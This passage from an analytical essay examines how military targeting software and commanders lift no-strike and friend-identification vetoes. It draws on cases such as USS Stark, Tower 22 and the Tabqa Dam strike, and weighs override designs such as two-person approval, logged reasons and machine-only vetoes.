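An armed force that uses these vetoes also needs a way to lift them, because an enemy can put a machine gun in a school and a record can be wrong. The force's own troops may die waiting if lifting a veto is too hard, but people learn to ignore vetoes that are too easy to lift.

### Lifting protection under American rules

Under the Joint Staff's 2015 instruction, only the regional commander or a designated deputy can normally change the status of a place on the no-strike list. When a hospital loses its protection, its medical code stays in the database for a time beside the new hostile one, so a program could misread the hospital's status.

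The software would need a record of the commander's decision, separate from the codes. If it rebuilt the no-strike list every night by searching for protected codes, it would put the hospital back on the list and block a strike the commander had approved. If it treated any hostile code as permission to strike, the hospital could lose its protection before the commander had decided.

Before a hospital loses its protection, the attacker must also give a warning, with "in all appropriate cases, a reasonable time limit", and the occupants must ignore it. The instruction cites the First Geneva Convention for this rule in a footnote. Software could enforce much of this by keeping the block until somebody recorded who gave the warning, when they gave it, and when the time limit expired. A person would still have to judge whether the limit was long enough to move the patients.

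The instruction lets troops shoot back at a listed place. It also allows urgent strikes on one before the lists are updated, but only if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for a military purpose. This second exception does not require anyone to be in danger. The Secretary of Defense can restrict both. The paragraph on exceptions does not repeat the duty to warn a hospital, and a lawyer might argue that no time limit is "appropriate" while someone is shooting from inside it.

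The collateral estimate is even less binding, and does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. The instruction warns against using it as the sole reason to delay fire, but commanders can still hold fire because the estimate is high and the identification is uncertain, or because the harm would be excessive. A program that stopped a strike only because the estimate was too high would go against that warning, unless the President or the Secretary of Defense had ordered such a limit. A hard veto based on casualties would therefore need a change in American policy as well as new software.

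### The price of holding fire

On 17 May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi fighter over the Persian Gulf and asked the pilot by radio to identify himself. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States at the time, and the crew held their fire. The jet launched two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. In February 1991, a software timing error caused the radar of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to search the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud missile. The battery did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

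No veto blocked a shot in either case, but a false friendly match could have had the same result.

An enemy can also exploit a veto. According to Jordan News' *A dam in Syria was on a 'No-Strike' list*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, ISIS fighters used protected sites in Syria as weapons depots, command centres and fighting positions. If nobody could lift the veto, these sites would shelter fighters permanently, and more would probably move in, endangering the civilians there.

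Fast exceptions have also saved lives. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, describe a 2018 battle at Deir al-Zour, Syria, in which 40 American special operators held off about 500 Russian mercenaries and pro-government Syrian troops overnight without an American casualty. They credit much of this outcome to air strikes in self-defence. A fully planned strike typically takes at least 24 hours to prepare, and by then the battle would have been over.

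How sure does an officer need to be that a veto is wrong before lifting it? Counting only lives, firing costs less on average than holding fire if the probability that the veto is wrong exceeds

deaths if the officer fires at a friend ÷ (deaths if the officer fires at a friend + deaths if the officer spares an enemy)

Suppose a track approaching a warship gives a valid friendly reply. Shooting it down kills two aircrew if it is a friend, and holding fire kills 100 sailors if it is a missile. To minimise expected deaths, the captain should fire whenever the probability of a missile exceeds 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 per cent. That means firing even if the track is 97 per cent likely to be a friend.

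A valid reply is usually strong enough evidence that a track is friendly to outweigh that case for overrides. In the earlier invented example, where 95 per cent of tracks were friendly, only about one valid reply in 18,600 came from an enemy. Even if only 5 per cent of tracks were friendly, about 1.9 per cent of valid replies would come from enemies, which is roughly the break-even point for an override. So overriding a valid reply will rarely make sense, even to save the ship, unless the captain has other evidence, such as a fault in matching replies to tracks. A no-strike entry deserves less confidence as it ages, because enemy troops can move into a listed school much more easily than they can forge an encrypted reply.

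### What happened at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, PBS NewsHour's *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024) carried an Associated Press report that the base might have let the drone pass by mistake because an American drone was returning at the same time. If so, the defenders mistook an attacker for a friend. The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* reported a newer assessment that seemed to contradict this.

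The Army's final investigation, as described in a Washington Post account published by Stars and Stripes (2025), fits neither report well. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a flight. A minute later, radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team was watching the landing, with a powerful camera trained on it. The unknown object, a drone, exploded at 5:35.

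Crew members told investigators they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". In the published account, nobody identified the attacker as a friend. The friendly drone may have distracted the crew, and the militants may have timed their attack to coincide with its landing. The Army withheld more than half of the report's roughly 4,500 pages, so relevant details may still be secret.

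Tower 22 is therefore a poor example of a wrongful veto. The base could not have shot the drone down anyway, because it had only electronic jamming equipment, and Army Central had denied its request for a system that could destroy drones. The crew could have used those four minutes to order everyone to take cover. A friend-identification check should never block that order, since a false alarm only interrupts some sleep. If commanders had relied on the first press reports, they might have loosened the rules that protect friendly drones, when the failure was that nobody had checked the unknown one.

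### The strike on the Tabqa Dam

In March 2017 ISIS held the Tabqa Dam on the Euphrates, Syria's largest dam, and hundreds of thousands of people lived in the valley below. The dam was on the American no-strike list, according to Jordan News, and a US military report had warned that bombing it could cause a flood that might kill tens of thousands of civilians.

On 26 March, Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, asked a B-52 bomber to attack fighters there. The bomber first dropped bombs that exploded in the air, to avoid damaging the structure. When the fighters stayed, it dropped three 2,000-pound bombs set to explode on impact, including at least one designed to penetrate bunkers. Two former officials said the unit had used an emergency procedure for self-defence, which let it attack without permission from the chain of command.

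The strike started a fire and disabled the equipment that let water through the dam, and the reservoir rose 50 feet. The United States and its Syrian partners, the Syrian government, Russia and ISIS agreed to stop fighting so that engineers could repair a crane and open the floodgates. Workers later found an unexploded bunker-penetrating bomb five floors down in the control tower.

Two days after the strike, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign, said in a statement quoted by Airwars that the dam was "not a coalition target" and that his forces used "non-cratering munitions" on military targets near it. US Central Command later acknowledged using the three large bombs but denied targeting the dam or sidestepping procedures. It said the bombs had hit only towers attached to the dam, and that it had approved limited strikes on those towers in advance. It added that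 its analysts had not expected such strikes to cause structural damage to the dam, and that the dam had not collapsed.

Central Command's account leaves some things unexplained. A unit with advance approval would not have needed emergency authority. In its own report on the strike, the military gave the purpose as "terrain denial", meaning keeping the enemy from using the place, and did not mention enemy fire. A bunker-penetrating bomb set to explode on impact is also hard to reconcile with Townsend's statement. The dam's survival only weakly supports the analysis, because at least one bomb failed to explode.

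Software could have enforced an approval like the one Central Command described. If the commander had authorised strikes on the towers, but only with bombs that explode in the air, a program could have allowed the first bombs and blocked the second set. The public does not know what the actual approval said. The program would have needed an outline separating the towers from the rest of the dam. It would also have had to run on the bomber, because the operators contacted the crew directly and their request might never have passed through the headquarters' planning software.

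### How an exception becomes routine

Task Force 9 relied on self-defence far beyond Tabqa. By late 2018 the unit was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the air strikes it called in, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. The figure came from an Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes.

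A journalist interviewed on the radio station WVAS said that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell in Syria, claimed self-defence to avoid asking the commander with authority over targets, who in its view too often refused or told it to wait. Stars and Stripes (2021) summarises the Times' finding that most of the cell's targets were ISIS fighters, but that it repeatedly killed people who had no part in the fighting because it disregarded safeguards.

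The same seems to have happened in Somalia. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019), a law journal article, quotes a 2016 Times report that the military had "routinely invoked" a self-defence exception for air strikes over the previous year, sometimes to help foreign partners when no Americans were at direct risk.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who directed such strikes, disputes this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that armed trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat while still miles away, as is an artillery piece within range. He says self-defence strikes "are the rules" rather than a way of stretching them. He also cites the official review that did not blame delegated authority for civilian casualties in the war against ISIS.

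Distance alone doesn't settle whether a strike was in self-defence, as Bryant says, but his examples don't establish that four strikes in five were. The review also covered only the period up to the end of 2017, before the 80 per cent figure. There is little evidence to settle the question. Self-defence strikes, which had the fewest checks beforehand, were also the hardest to review afterwards. The American office that tracked civilian harm received significantly less video of them than of planned strikes, according to a Rand study cited by Waldman and Paradis.

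A deadly failure to fire can also lead to looser rules for everyone. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Less than fourteen months later, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The crew's misreading of the airliner's code and altitude was a more direct cause, but the rules also encouraged them to act early.

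Recent American policy has moved in the same direction. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Hegseth had eased limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones. That September he told generals and admirals that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and he used the same phrase in the first days of the war with Iran in 2026. These statements did not remove anything from a no-strike list, but an officer deciding whether to lift a veto can infer from them that superiors are more likely to forgive a wrongful strike than a wrongful veto.

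In InterAction's 2020 paper *Applying the DoD Policy on Civilian Harm to Protection of Civilians*, a group of aid and human rights organisations wrote that the law of war requires positive identification and no-strike lists whatever the pace of operations. They were answering supporters of looser rules, who argue that a major war leaves no time for stricter ones. If an enemy jams surveillance drones, for example, commanders still need to identify targets another way. The organisations also doubted that overwhelming force spares civilians by shortening a war, and thought planners should test that assumption.

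### Designing the override

People override a check more readily if it is often wrong. Hospitals have seen this with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings, many of which were irrelevant to the patient. A command that wants few overrides therefore has to remove closed schools from its no-strike list as well as add new ones.

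A *two-person override* requires a second officer to agree. Suppose a check blocks 1,000 strikes, 900 of them correctly, and an officer mistakenly lifts 20 per cent of the correct vetoes and also lifts 90 per cent of the wrongful ones.

| Who has to agree | Correct vetoes lifted by mistake | Wrongful vetoes lifted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 180 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Two officers who judge separately | 36 of 900 | 81 of 100 |
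| Two officers, the second copying the first half the time | 108 of 900 | about 86 of 100 |

The second officer prevents 144 mistakes and blocks nine more lawful strikes, but only if both officers review the evidence independently. If the second officer agrees out of habit or deference half the time, half of that benefit is lost. The second officer should therefore be outside the first one's chain of command, or at least should answer before seeing the first one's decision.

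*Higher approval* sends the question to a more senior officer, who has less reason to save a particular mission but usually knows less about the scene. It can also become a formality, as Gersten's account of his calls to General Austin suggests. It suits planned strikes better than emergencies, though it can be used in both. At Deir al-Zour, the orders appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar even though the Americans were under attack, while the strike on the Tabqa Dam surprised staff at the same centre.

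A *logged reason* takes only a few seconds to enter. For a self-defence override, the program could ask which unit is in danger, where it is and what is threatening it, then compare the answers with the unit's reported position. Bryant's trucks and artillery show why the program should not refuse a strike because of distance, but it could mark the strike for review. At Tabqa, the recorded purpose of "terrain denial" did not match the self-defence procedure that the unit reportedly used, as anyone who compared the two could have seen. No one in the unit faced discipline.

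Someone therefore has to read the log. Waldman and Paradis propose a compulsory review of every strike that bypasses the normal process, to discourage units from declaring everything self-defence. The workload would itself discourage overuse, provided the unit itself had to supply the video and the staff time. If a unit calls in 500 strikes a month and each review takes four hours, the reviews take 100 hours a month when 5 per cent of strikes bypass the process and 1,600 hours when 80 per cent do.

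How long an override lasts also matters. Moving a hospital to a target list leaves it open to attack until somebody moves it back, even if a sniper who fired from its roof has left and patients are still inside. The Joint Staff only recommends periodic reviews in the meantime. An override could instead cover one strike or one day, after which the block would return automatically.

The last design is a *machine-only veto*, which applies to the software but not the commander. The target recommender could never propose a listed school or pass one to a weapon. An officer who wanted to attack the school would have to nominate it personally, with evidence from outside the recommender, and go through the ordinary process for changing its status. Troops under fire could still shoot back or call for help by radio.

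This arrangement fits American rules with little change, since it removes none of a commander's authority. A wrongful veto would delay a strike by the time a person takes to prepare it. That could be hours for a building, and the delay may be too long for a missile launcher hidden beside one. The arrangement would also stop the recommender from generating hundreds of exceptions a day for tired officers to approve. But it would not have stopped the strike at Tabqa, where people chose the target and called the bomber, so an armed force would still need the log and the review for strikes that people order.
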